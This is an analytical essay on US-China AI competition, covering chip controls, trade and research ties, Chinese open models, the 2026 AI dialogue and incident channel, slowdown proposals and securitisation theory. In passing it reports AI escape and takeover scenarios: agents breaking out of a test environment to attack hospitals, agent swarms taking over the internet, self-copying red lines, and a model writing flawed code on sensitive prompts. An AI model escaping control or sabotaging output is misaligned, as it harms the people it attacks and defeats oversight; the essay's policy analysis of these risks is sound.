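Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* argues that each power is trying to push the rest of the world into its own camp. Some American policies do this, such as the chip licences that Malaysia and Indonesia now need. But countries with money or a large market have been able to bargain.

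The EU signed the Pax Silica declaration, and Europe depends heavily on American cloud companies and models. It wants to depend on them less, and in 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion plan for very large AI computing centres. Bryson and Malikova emphasised that Europe also has power through regulation, because foreign companies will obey its rules to keep its customers, as they did with its privacy law. Lately the EU has used this power more cautiously. In the summer of 2026 it delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by 16 months, though the Act's transparency rules took effect in August.

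Countries in the American camp aren't guaranteed access to American technology. Tanner and colleagues report that many members of Pax Silica wanted reassurance in July that they would keep their access to the best American models, because the US government had held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. A country that worries about losing that access has good reason to keep a Chinese model as a backup.

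India practises the "multialignment" that Buzan thinks most great powers now follow. It has banned hundreds of Chinese apps, including TikTok, since a deadly border clash in 2020. Yet in January 2025 its technology minister said that India would host DeepSeek's models on its own servers. That August Donald Trump raised tariffs on Indian goods to 50 per cent, partly because India was buying Russian oil, and six months later India joined Pax Silica. The Indian government also rents out tens of thousands of AI chips to local companies at subsidised prices, because it wants models that work in Indian languages and belong to Indians.

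The Gulf states have cheap energy and a lot of money to invest, and NDTV's *The New AI Cold War* ranks Saudi Arabia and the UAE among the top countries for AI computing. They had to choose between American and Chinese hardware. G42, the UAE's main AI company, sold its Chinese investments and removed Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In November 2025 Washington allowed G42 and a Saudi company to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips. But the Gulf states didn't have to make the same choice about software. In September 2025 a university in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a reasoning model that its researchers built on a model from China's Alibaba and ran on an American company's chips.

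This suggests that the world may divide over chips, which are scarce and which Washington can attach conditions to, long before it divides over models, which anyone can download. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, expects more fragmentation than a split into two camps. Governments that fear depending on foreigners are paying for their own "sovereign" AI, which could over time produce several competing groups with incompatible technology. Bego calls the forecast speculative and accepts that the United States and China are still firmly ahead. She expects this more fragmented world to be more distrustful and more militarised.

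The First Cold War was full of countries that refused to choose a side, so the existence of such countries today doesn't disprove a new one. By the 1980s around 100 states belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement, which tried to stay out of both blocs. Many benefited from this for a time. When the United States withdrew its offer to pay for Egypt's Aswan High Dam in 1956, the Soviet Union paid instead. Today, though, the core of each camp is missing. China has no equivalent of the Warsaw Pact, and America's closest allies now worry about Washington as well as Beijing.

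### Trade, papers and people

The United States and the Soviet Union traded very little with each other. Their trade peaked in 1979 at about $4.5 billion, roughly 1 per cent of American goods trade and equal to about $20 billion today. A year later it had fallen by more than half, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and an American embargo on grain. American goods trade with China was about $580 billion in 2024. It fell by more than a quarter in the tariff war of 2025, to about $415 billion, which was still some 20 times the Soviet peak after adjusting for inflation. Nvidia's sales to China in their best year nearly matched that inflation-adjusted peak.

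Research has connected the two countries even more closely. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, found that Chinese scientists wrote more joint papers with Americans than with colleagues in any other country, with Britain second. Stanford's AI Index counted about four times as many joint American-Chinese AI papers in 2021 as in 2010, although growth had almost stopped by 2021. Collaboration has continued since. Wired found that 141 of the 5,290 papers at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, had authors at both American and Chinese institutions. That was about 3 per cent, the same share as the year before.

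That 3 per cent understates the connection, because it misses people who have moved. The think tank MacroPolo studied the researchers who wrote the best papers at NeurIPS in 2022. Of those who worked at American institutions, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. When Meta set up its superintelligence laboratory in 2025, seven of the first eleven researchers it announced came from China. American AI would lose far more than Chinese AI if all the researchers who have moved went home. In the First Cold War, by contrast, Soviet scientists who reached the United States were mostly defectors or emigrants, and very few could go back to Moscow for a conference.

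### Chinese models in American companies

American companies are also using Chinese AI software. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees reported that both startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They cited Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, a popular coding tool, and found that companies chose these models because they were cheap, easy to customise and effective. Airbnb's chief executive had said much the same a year earlier about Alibaba's Qwen, which the company uses to help answer customers.

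The chairmen regard this as a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend barring Chinese models from work on federal contracts and from sensitive infrastructure. They also want the United States to build up its own open models.

The risk in using a Chinese open-weight model comes from what the model does. A company that runs it on its own computers doesn't send its data to China, and nobody in Beijing can switch it off. But in November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious security flaws up to 50 per cent more often when the request mentioned a subject politically sensitive in China, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike didn't conclude that anyone had planned this, and it may be a side effect of political training. A bank using the model would want to know about the flaws whatever their cause.

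The chairmen's recommendations fit these risks fairly well, since they would keep Chinese models away from power grids and government work but let a holiday company choose any model. The chairmen's call for American open models may have more effect than the bans, because companies are choosing Chinese models for price and quality and would presumably switch to a better option.

American officials accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models, and American companies then build products on the resulting models. This is odd for two countries in a supposed AI cold war, and it may not last. Al Majalla cites a Reuters report that Chinese officials were considering limits on foreigners' access to some of China's most advanced AI.

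### Can close partners be in a cold war?

Many people think that ties like these rule out a cold war, because each side would lose too much from a real break, and that the quarrels must be closer to an ordinary trade dispute. Buzan told Kot that such critics check whether the present has the hallmarks of the First Cold War, such as economic separation. Buzan doesn't mention trade in either of his own two conditions, and the two sides in his Second Cold War traded heavily, although he also writes that economic interdependence contradicted "cold warring".

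His view has some historical support, since trade has never guaranteed peace. Britain was Germany's largest export market in 1913, a year before the two went to war. If countries that trade on that scale can fight a world war, they can surely also be in a cold war.

Trade can also give states ways to harm each other. In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described "weaponised interdependence", in which a state that controls a hub others depend on can use it to spy on them or cut them off. The chip and magnet disputes are examples. The Soviet Union could do almost nothing to the American economy short of bombing it, but China stopped a Ford production line by requiring export licences for magnets.

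Still, Buzan's view needs qualifying if Washington and Beijing avoid war mainly because it would ruin both their economies. In that case his second condition, restraint from fear of weapons of mass destruction, is not the main reason they avoid it. Heavy trade also makes a fight more damaging, so fewer disputes will seem worth one. Interdependence therefore makes a cold war less likely and harder to recognise, but not impossible.

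How much economic ties restrain the two governments depends on the kind of tie. The dispute over magnets threatened both economies, and both governments soon backed down. The use of Chinese models may be the fastest-growing connection between the two AI industries, but it gives neither government much reason to hold back. If relations broke down, Airbnb could keep using the version of Qwen it has already downloaded, and Alibaba would lose no revenue.

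## Talks between Washington and Beijing on AI

Since 2023 the two governments have also talked directly about AI, with long gaps between meetings. By December 2026 the talks had produced a joint promise about nuclear weapons, a dialogue, and an agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents, but neither government had accepted any limit on the AI it builds.

### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, in November 2023 and agreed that their officials should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI. Neither government announced a pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command, which newspapers had predicted. Biden also wanted to restore military contacts, most of which China had cut off in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Xi agreed to restore them. He wanted relief from U.S. export controls, which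 he said hurt China's legitimate interests, but did not get it.

The officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, while the foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese one. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) says that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail. The Chinese brought foreign-policy specialists who wanted Washington to lift its export controls.

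The two governments issued no joint statement after the meeting. In their separate accounts, the Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. China wanted the United Nations to lead the writing of rules for AI, but the United States did not endorse this. Singer calls the meeting a failure, while Geopolitechs describes it as meaningful that the two sides could discuss the subject calmly at all.

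Biden and Xi met for the last time in Lima in November 2024, and both said that people, not AI, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The American commission that Garcia criticised had asked for such a declaration in 2021. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter aisafetychina, credits the Geneva meeting with producing the declaration. In the Brookings commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) are more doubtful that either side conceded anything. They think both governments already considered the policy wise and negotiated only when and where to say so. This is certainly true of the United States, since the Pentagon had published the same policy in 2022.

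The promise also covers only the decision to launch, not the software used to detect incoming missiles. A president could keep the promise and still launch because of a false alarm from an AI system. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, whom aisafetychina quotes, thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic. He would prefer that the two countries work out detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risks, and bring in Russia, Britain and France.

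### The Beijing summit of May 2026

The Trump administration showed little interest in talks with Beijing on AI during its first year. MacCarthy and Schonander say this changed on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic revealed how good its Mythos model was at finding software flaws. Anthropic's programme for repairing such flaws grew to include 150 organisations in 15 countries, but no Chinese organisations, and Dario Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

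Mythos gave both governments a concern beyond their rivalry. Singer wrote on the eve of the summit that Chinese models would soon have similar abilities, and that criminals could misuse a model from either country. He also thought China was better prepared for talks than it had been in 2024. The Shanghai AI Laboratory had begun testing models for extreme risks, and Jack Clark of Anthropic said its results were similar to his own company's.

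Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Afterwards China's foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed on a dialogue between governments, while the White House made no formal announcement for some time. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, described a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other groups outside government control. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, had spoken more broadly of the need to "check brakes before setting off". Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails, but that it was hard to agree on them with a competitor.

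Americans who favoured the talks disagreed about what to ask for. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wanted agreements that would limit Chinese AI development somewhat and American development a little. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, proposed a way to manage crises, with agreed red lines on matters such as cyberattacks and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander thought both ideas too ambitious. They wanted experts to compare methods of testing models and preventing accidents, without either side making its precautions depend on the other's. They also suggested that each side might promise to contact the other about urgent matters.

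### What they agreed in Washington

Bessent had expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they came after about eighteen. On 20 September he proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan, and they did not discuss chip controls (Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026)). China's commerce ministry later called this round of trade talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026)). Trade negotiators had thus replaced the diplomats and security officials who met in Geneva. The negotiators were used to making deals with each other, but few of them could judge whether a model had escaped its developers' control.

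Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments announced the results on 25 and 26 September. Their accounts agree in substance that the two sides would hold a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

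The American and Chinese accounts of the talks differ over what to call the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) calls them a dialogue on artificial intelligence and does not mention a change of name. Trump's term covers all AI, including systems far short of superintelligence in the usual sense. Its use in the titles of American rules and talks is therefore not evidence that officials expect machines far more capable than humans.

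Washington also wanted to keep the deal small. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China has always wanted wider participation. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned in May that AI governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers.

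### Did the November round take place?

Nobody has publicly confirmed that the round of AI talks scheduled for November took place. On 10 November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi's coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The two leaders met there on 19 November. Five days later, the caption to a column by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the round as scheduled for that month. If it took place, it was probably in the last week of November, and its results are unknown.

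After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not launch major military actions on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go well beyond the nuclear promise made in Lima. But the official Chinese account, reproduced in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports Xi saying only that AI must always remain under human control, and mentions no military agreement. Trump said that he and Xi agreed guardrails were good (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

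Perhaps Xi said it and Chinese officials chose not to publish it, or perhaps Bessent turned a general remark into a specific one. Even under Bessent's version, both governments could keep the promise and still build most of the weapons that diplomats were arguing about at the UN that same week. For example, if a general orders an attack, a drone that picks its own targets during it has not started a major operation on its own.

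### How an incident channel would work

In May, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned that one country might mistake a malfunction in another's AI for a deliberate attack. Among other modest steps, she proposed a way of communicating about AI incidents. The September agreement includes a way to do this.

If AI agents at an American company escaped a test environment and started breaking into the computers of Chinese hospitals, the company would have to notice and tell Washington. An official there would have to decide that the incident was serious enough to send Beijing a message. Someone in Beijing would have to receive the message, perhaps in the middle of the night, and pass it to the people considering retaliation, who would have to believe it.

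Few of the rules for these steps are public. Stan reports that the American proposal covered AI incidents that threaten national security, but the White House has not said which incidents count. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what the two sides would tell each other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that nobody has said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

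Chinese negotiators apparently see the same gaps. A source close to them told Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, that they ran short of time in September and left the specifics for November. The account's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* suggests the questions to settle: what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, which incidents each side must report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens if one side doesn't report.

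The government receiving a message could check only some of it. In the hospital example, Chinese engineers could study the attacking software and trace some of the traffic. But they couldn't inspect the American company's records, and they might not be able to tell from the software whether a person had ordered the attack. A government that had attacked on purpose could therefore use the channel to claim the attack was an accident.

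A message would be more convincing if it included information that helped the recipient, such as a list of the machines the agents were using or a description of the flaw they were exploiting. An attacker would be reluctant to reveal this, but so would an intelligence agency that wanted to use the same flaw. This is one reason an honest government might send a message too vague to be believed.

The sender may also know too little. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that almost all Chinese models are open-source and that users can change them without the developer's knowledge. If criminals in a third country used a copy of Alibaba's Qwen to attack American banks, Alibaba might not know about the attack until it was reported in the news. A Chinese duty officer would have no useful information to give, and American officials might not believe that the officer knew so little.

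A government may also prefer to keep quiet about an accident. The Soviet Union waited two days to announce the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, by which time Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. A channel is also useless if the other side does not answer. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Beijing has often withheld such contacts when relations are bad and the contacts are most needed.

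### The hotline of 1963

Berkowitz reports that some have likened the new channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", the hotline between Moscow and Washington. The two governments set up the hotline after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, during which a crucial letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about twelve hours to reach Washington in full. It was a pair of teleprinter links, never a telephone. The designers chose text because a leader speaking through an interpreter might be misunderstood or say something rash.

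| | Moscow-Washington hotline, 1963 | US-China AI incident channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a message | Any emergency that a leader considers urgent enough | "Serious" AI incidents, not publicly defined |
| Who sends it | The head of government, through operators on duty day and night | Not announced |
| What the receiver can check | Movements of ships, aircraft and missiles | Damage to its own networks, but often not the cause |
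| How the two sides keep it working | Hourly test messages | Not announced |

The hotline proved useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israel attacked an American spy ship, the *Liberty*, apparently by mistake, the United States sent planes from an aircraft carrier, and Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leadership that they were going to help the ship. Soviet forces in the Mediterranean could check this by watching where the planes flew. A government would rarely be able to check a message about an AI incident so easily.

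A less famous agreement, made between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1971, is a closer precedent for the AI channel because it also dealt with accidents involving dangerous technology. The two countries promised to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon, and to use the hotline for urgent cases. That agreement was easier to draft, because everyone knew what a nuclear weapon was and governments owned all of them. Private companies run the leading AI models, and Washington and Beijing have not yet said publicly which kinds of AI misbehaviour their channel covers.

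A truthful, timely warning can still fail if it doesn't reach the right people. Norway told Russia weeks in advance about a rocket it launched in January 1995 to study the northern lights. The warning never reached the Russian radar crews, who took the rocket for a possible American missile, and Boris Yeltsin's aides brought him the briefcase for ordering a nuclear strike. An AI channel that connects only to a trade official would have the same weakness, unless that official could quickly reach the officers who defend the country's networks.

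### What unofficial meetings have produced

Experts from both countries met throughout the official freeze. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) helps run the best-established series, which began in 2019. CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a round in Dubai in November 2025. More than 30 people attended, including Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official. They worked on a scheme for grading AI risks and tried to agree on what "loss of control" means. They also rehearsed two scenarios, one about threats from non-state groups and the other about AI systems that behave inconsistently.

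These unofficial meetings bind nobody, and outsiders cannot easily tell which ones are useful. But the Dubai agenda looks very similar to the questions that Yuyuan Tantian listed for the official dialogue ten months later, including how to grade risks and how to define losing control. Officials often consult the same experts, so the unofficial meetings probably gave the governments some of their vocabulary.

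A separate series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brings scientists together. In Beijing in March 2024, prominent Western and Chinese researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, endorsed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. Neither government has adopted the red lines, but they show that leading scientists in both countries can agree on what they fear. The Geneva delegations reached no such agreement two months later.

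Yuyuan Tantian also spoke to Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who suggested that his state could try cooperating with China while Washington moved slowly. California can write safety rules for the companies based there, but it could hardly run an incident channel, because the information that would make a warning credible may be secret and belong to the federal government.

### Slowing down with a rival behind

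On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei went further and called for a slowdown, warning that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed his call.

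Trump rejected it the next day, arguing that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *'Silent Cold War'* (2026), an Al Jazeera article republished by Dominican Republic Post. Amodei's November essay was more specific. He proposed that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. He also wanted outside testing and government power to block risky training, but opposed a general pause.

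The American lead, four to eight months on public tests, limits how long American companies could wait if Chinese companies did not. They would still be ahead after a single delay of two or three months, but each new generation of models would bring another delay. An eight-month lead would survive three delays of two months, while a four-month lead would disappear during the second delay of three months. These estimates are too pessimistic if Chinese companies depend on copying American models, because a delay would then slow them too, and too optimistic if automated research makes each month matter more.

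Amodei proposes protecting the American lead by denying China advanced chips and stopping distillation. That makes sense for a country that slows down alone, but it makes a joint slowdown harder, since Beijing is unlikely to join an effort whose American supporters want to use the time to keep China behind. Guo Jiakun, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, replied that "fomenting various threats" and malicious competition would disrupt the global governance of AI. The state-run Global Times called the approach a "silent AI Cold War".

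The charge of fear-mongering doesn't fit what Chinese officials and experts say elsewhere. In May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential foreign-policy think tank in Beijing, warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial disasters, and cited Mythos as a sign of how fast the risk was growing. Xi asked for AI to stay under human control. But Beijing rejects the conclusion that the danger justifies keeping chips from China. It has a point, because a model trained on fewer chips isn't necessarily safer. However, Amodei asked for limits on his own company first, which would be strange if the slowdown were only a trick to hold China back.

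Some people favor easing American chip controls in return for stronger Chinese safety measures. Singer thinks the United States should refuse such a deal, as it did in 2024. The deal would also be hard to enforce, because American inspectors could not easily tell whether Chinese laboratories were keeping their promises, and China would already have the chips. Neither government has publicly proposed a joint slowdown, and at the Shenzhen summit Trump opposed any global rules that might stifle AI.

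### Can enemies talk this much?

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and expected to meet again in Miami in December. At the height of détente, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev met about once a year, and no American president met a Soviet leader between June 1979 and November 1985. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Frequent meetings and friendly words between leaders don't by themselves rule out a cold war between their governments.

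The First Cold War shows why this conclusion is premature. On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they did not mention AI (Xinhua's *Full text* (2026)). Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had made the same vow 41 years earlier, in November 1985 (Croucher (2026), *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*). At the time, Soviet troops were fighting in Afghanistan, and the United States was arming the Afghans who fought them. On Buzan's definition, enemies in a cold war would be expected to make such vows.

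Countries can also exchange safety advice while remaining rivals. In the early 1960s American officials told the Soviet Union about the electronic locks they were putting on nuclear weapons, because they wanted Soviet weapons to have locks too. If Bessent's experts explain to Chinese colleagues how to test a model for dangerous abilities, they will be doing much the same thing.

The subject of the talks is more informative than their number. American and British government testers examine models together, while the United States and China have agreed to warn each other of serious incidents, partly so that neither mistakes an accident for an attack. This precaution is worth taking only between governments that can imagine attacking each other's networks. It would make sense in a cold war, but also in a cold peace that the two sides weren't sure would last.

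The American-Soviet talks also went much further. By 1972, nine years after the hotline opened, the two governments had signed treaties that capped their long-range missile launchers and missile defences, and each could count the other's launchers by satellite. They accepted those limits when neither expected to get far enough ahead to be safe. Washington still hopes to stay ahead in AI. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that believes this has little reason to accept limits on its own models.

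## What happens when AI is treated as a security threat

When Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, calls America's lead in AI a defence, he puts AI in the same class as missiles and border guards. He could just as easily have called it an export industry, and the choice affects what a government feels entitled to do. Barry Buzan, who later wrote about new cold wars, developed a theory of such choices with Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. Their book *Security* (1998) explains how a subject becomes a security issue, a process known as securitisation.

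### Securitisation in four steps

1. A speaker with authority, such as a president or a general, presents something as a threat.
2. The speaker says that it endangers the survival of something people value, usually their country.
3. An audience accepts this. Who the audience is depends on whose consent the speaker needs, which could be voters, legislators, generals or party officials.
4. The speaker can then take exceptional measures, such as secrecy, emergency powers or force, that the audience would not normally tolerate.

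If the audience rejects the warning, it remains only a "securitising move", and many of these fail. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) stresses that success proves only that the speaker was persuasive. It does not show whether the country is in danger, because true and false warnings go through the same four steps.

In *Against Aschenbrenner*, a blogger who writes as Deogin (2024) imagines a country building a coal power station near its border, where the smoke kills ten of its neighbour's citizens every year. Nobody would expect the neighbour to bomb the power station. But if the same country fired a missile that killed five people, the neighbour might well bomb the launch site. The number of deaths therefore doesn't decide which is a security matter. How the act is described doesn't fully decide it either, since a missile attack is deliberate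 and more may follow.

### The chip controls of 2022

The American ban on selling advanced chips to China went through all four steps. The speaker was Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, who said in September 2022 that the United States needed the largest possible lead in chips. He said this at a conference run by the organisation that Eric Schmidt had founded to continue the work of his commission, which had made much the same case in 2021.

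Sullivan said that American military superiority was in danger, and called leadership in computing a "national security imperative". Three weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the controls, saying that China used advanced chips to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to speed up its military's decisions. Nobody claimed that selling more A100 chips to Chinese companies would threaten the survival of the United States, so the danger was less grave than in the theory's textbook cases.

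Joe Biden didn't need a vote in Congress to restrict chip exports, because a 2018 law already let the president restrict exports on national security grounds. His audience was everyone who could have made the controls fail, above all Congress, the chip companies and the allies that make chipmaking machines. Republicans complained mainly that the controls had gaps. Nvidia redesigned its chips instead of going to court, and the Netherlands and Japan added their own restrictions in 2023.

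The measures went well beyond an ordinary trade rule. BIS forbade American citizens and permanent residents, wherever they lived, to help advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence. Governments don't often restrict which civilian companies their citizens may work for in a country with which they are at peace. The ban took effect within five days, before the public could comment, and the Dutch firm ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China.

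Officials can also stop treating a subject as a security matter, which Wæver called desecuritisation. Donald Trump's sales of H20 and H200 chips look like an example, since he bargained over them as he would over an ordinary export such as soybeans. But BIS still said that national security required the sales. Once officials have defended a policy on security grounds, they seem to find it hard to defend the opposite policy on any other grounds.

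Other attempts to present AI as a security threat have not led to the measures they called for. In November 2024 the USCC, the commission that advises Congress on China, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* called the evidence for it "threadbare". The commission had authority and described a grave danger, but Congress set up no such programme in the following year.

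### What 25 American texts have in common

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied how Americans talk about AI and security in 25 texts from government bodies, scientific and technical organisations, and the press. Each text had to be an official document or public statement by someone with power or recognised expertise. For the government texts, they searched departments' websites for documents that explicitly connected AI with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, and they kept some that didn't fit their expectations. They tagged passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", and counted which appeared most often and which appeared together.

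Researchers found two kinds of security language in the texts they studied, one about threats and the other about risks. Two of the texts used the language of ordinary politics, which differs from both.

| | Threat | Risk | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker describes | An enemy or danger that could destroy something | Conditions that could lead to harm later | A problem that people can manage |
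| What it justifies | Secrecy and emergency action | Precautions and safety margins | Trade-offs with other goals |
| An invented example about AI | China will dominate us unless we get there first | A future model might help someone make a virus, so developers should test for it | Data centres bring jobs but raise electricity bills |

The language of threat and the language of risk are easy to tell apart in the documents that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compare most closely. In the 2019 interim report of Schmidt's commission, 10.7 per cent of the tags were for militarisation and 3.3 per cent for regulation. In Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, the figures were 1.6 and 20.3 per cent. The two researchers think this is mostly because security bodies talk about threats and civilian departments about risks. They note that most of the threat-based documents came from Trump's first term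 and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's, but they consider this inconclusive.

With so few texts, the comparison can't show which difference mattered, because a commission's report and a president's order differ in author, purpose and date. The counts also don't measure what governments do. The Biden administration wrote the mildly worded order of 2023 a year after it imposed the chip controls. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells say that one of the order's main demands, that developers report on how they train and test their largest models, could easily belong to ordinary politics, like the rules for medicines or aircraft. That is true of the demand itself, but Biden's calmly worded order based it on emergency powers under the Defense Production Act, a law that Congress passed for the Korean War.

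Describing AI as a threat and describing it as a risk both have drawbacks, according to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells. Talk of threats helps officials bypass normal decision-making and diverts money from other needs to strategic projects. Talk of risks can make people feel permanently unsafe and get them used to watching themselves and each other. On balance, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer talk of risks because it doesn't require naming an enemy, which leaves more room for agreements between countries. In the long run, they want governments to handle most AI problems through ordinary policy.

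But they think that national security measures can benefit other countries even when the motive is selfish. If Washington makes AI companies guard their models against Chinese spies, the models will also be harder for terrorists to steal. If it makes the companies remove dangerous knowledge of biology from their models, people in every country are a little safer.

### How Beijing uses security

Chinese leaders need other people's cooperation on AI, just as an American president has to persuade Congress and the public. Their plans achieve nothing unless thousands of local officials and companies act on them. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argues that the central government presents AI as a security issue to mobilise these officials and companies, as well as intellectuals and the general public. The message is easy to believe because many Chinese people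 have long worried about their country's technological weakness, and the Communist Party worries about staying in power.

Jinghan Zeng, a political scientist now at City University of Hong Kong, thinks treating AI as a security threat could backfire on China. Talk of security persuades people at home, but it pushes the country towards an inward-looking nationalism that could damage its AI industry. The evidence so far is mixed. Beijing kept out American chips that Chinese companies badly wanted, which fits Zeng's warning, but those same companies give their models away to the whole world.

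*ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) describes two fears that ChatGPT's release in November 2022 raised in Beijing, that China was losing ground to the United States and that the technology could threaten the regime. A chatbot that will discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre with anyone who asks is a problem for a government that censors the subject, even if a Chinese company built it. OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in China, and in early 2023 regulators reportedly told large Chinese companies not to provide access to it. That April, China's internet regulator published draft rules requiring AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values".

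But the final rules, which took effect in August 2023, were softer. They exempted models that companies didn't offer to the public and replaced some strict requirements about training data with a duty to make an effort. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) explains such shifts as part of a cycle. Chinese AI policy has moved between control and growth since 2017, depending on how strong the leaders think China's technology and economy are, and in 2023 both looked weak.

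Chinese scholars also wrote about both worries at once. In *A Reshaped World*, researchers at Huaqiao University argued that leadership in AI would affect the global distribution of power because it brings higher productivity, influence over technical standards and control of information. Of these, only control of information is unusual to list alongside productivity, and Western accounts of the race tend to leave it out.

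### Does fear on one side cause fear on the other?

He and Heeks collect most of the critics' warnings about AI cold-war talk. These warnings are separate causal claims, though critics often treat them as one, and some have much better evidence than others.

One view is that the United States and China are in a security dilemma, where each takes steps for its own safety that frighten the other into responding. John Herz, an American political scientist, named the problem in 1950. Robert Jervis explained in 1978 that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and a state can't tell whether its neighbour's weapons are for attack or defence. Tanks are more alarming than fortresses, for example, because they can be used for either.

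It is harder to tell whether a rival's AI is meant for military use than whether a tank is. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, a master's thesis at Oxford, asks how easily a state can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. When it can't, it has to guess at a rival's intentions. American officials can't know whether a Chinese data centre will be used to forecast the weather or guide missiles, so they try to restrict chips for both. That looks to Beijing like an attempt to hold back the whole Chinese economy.

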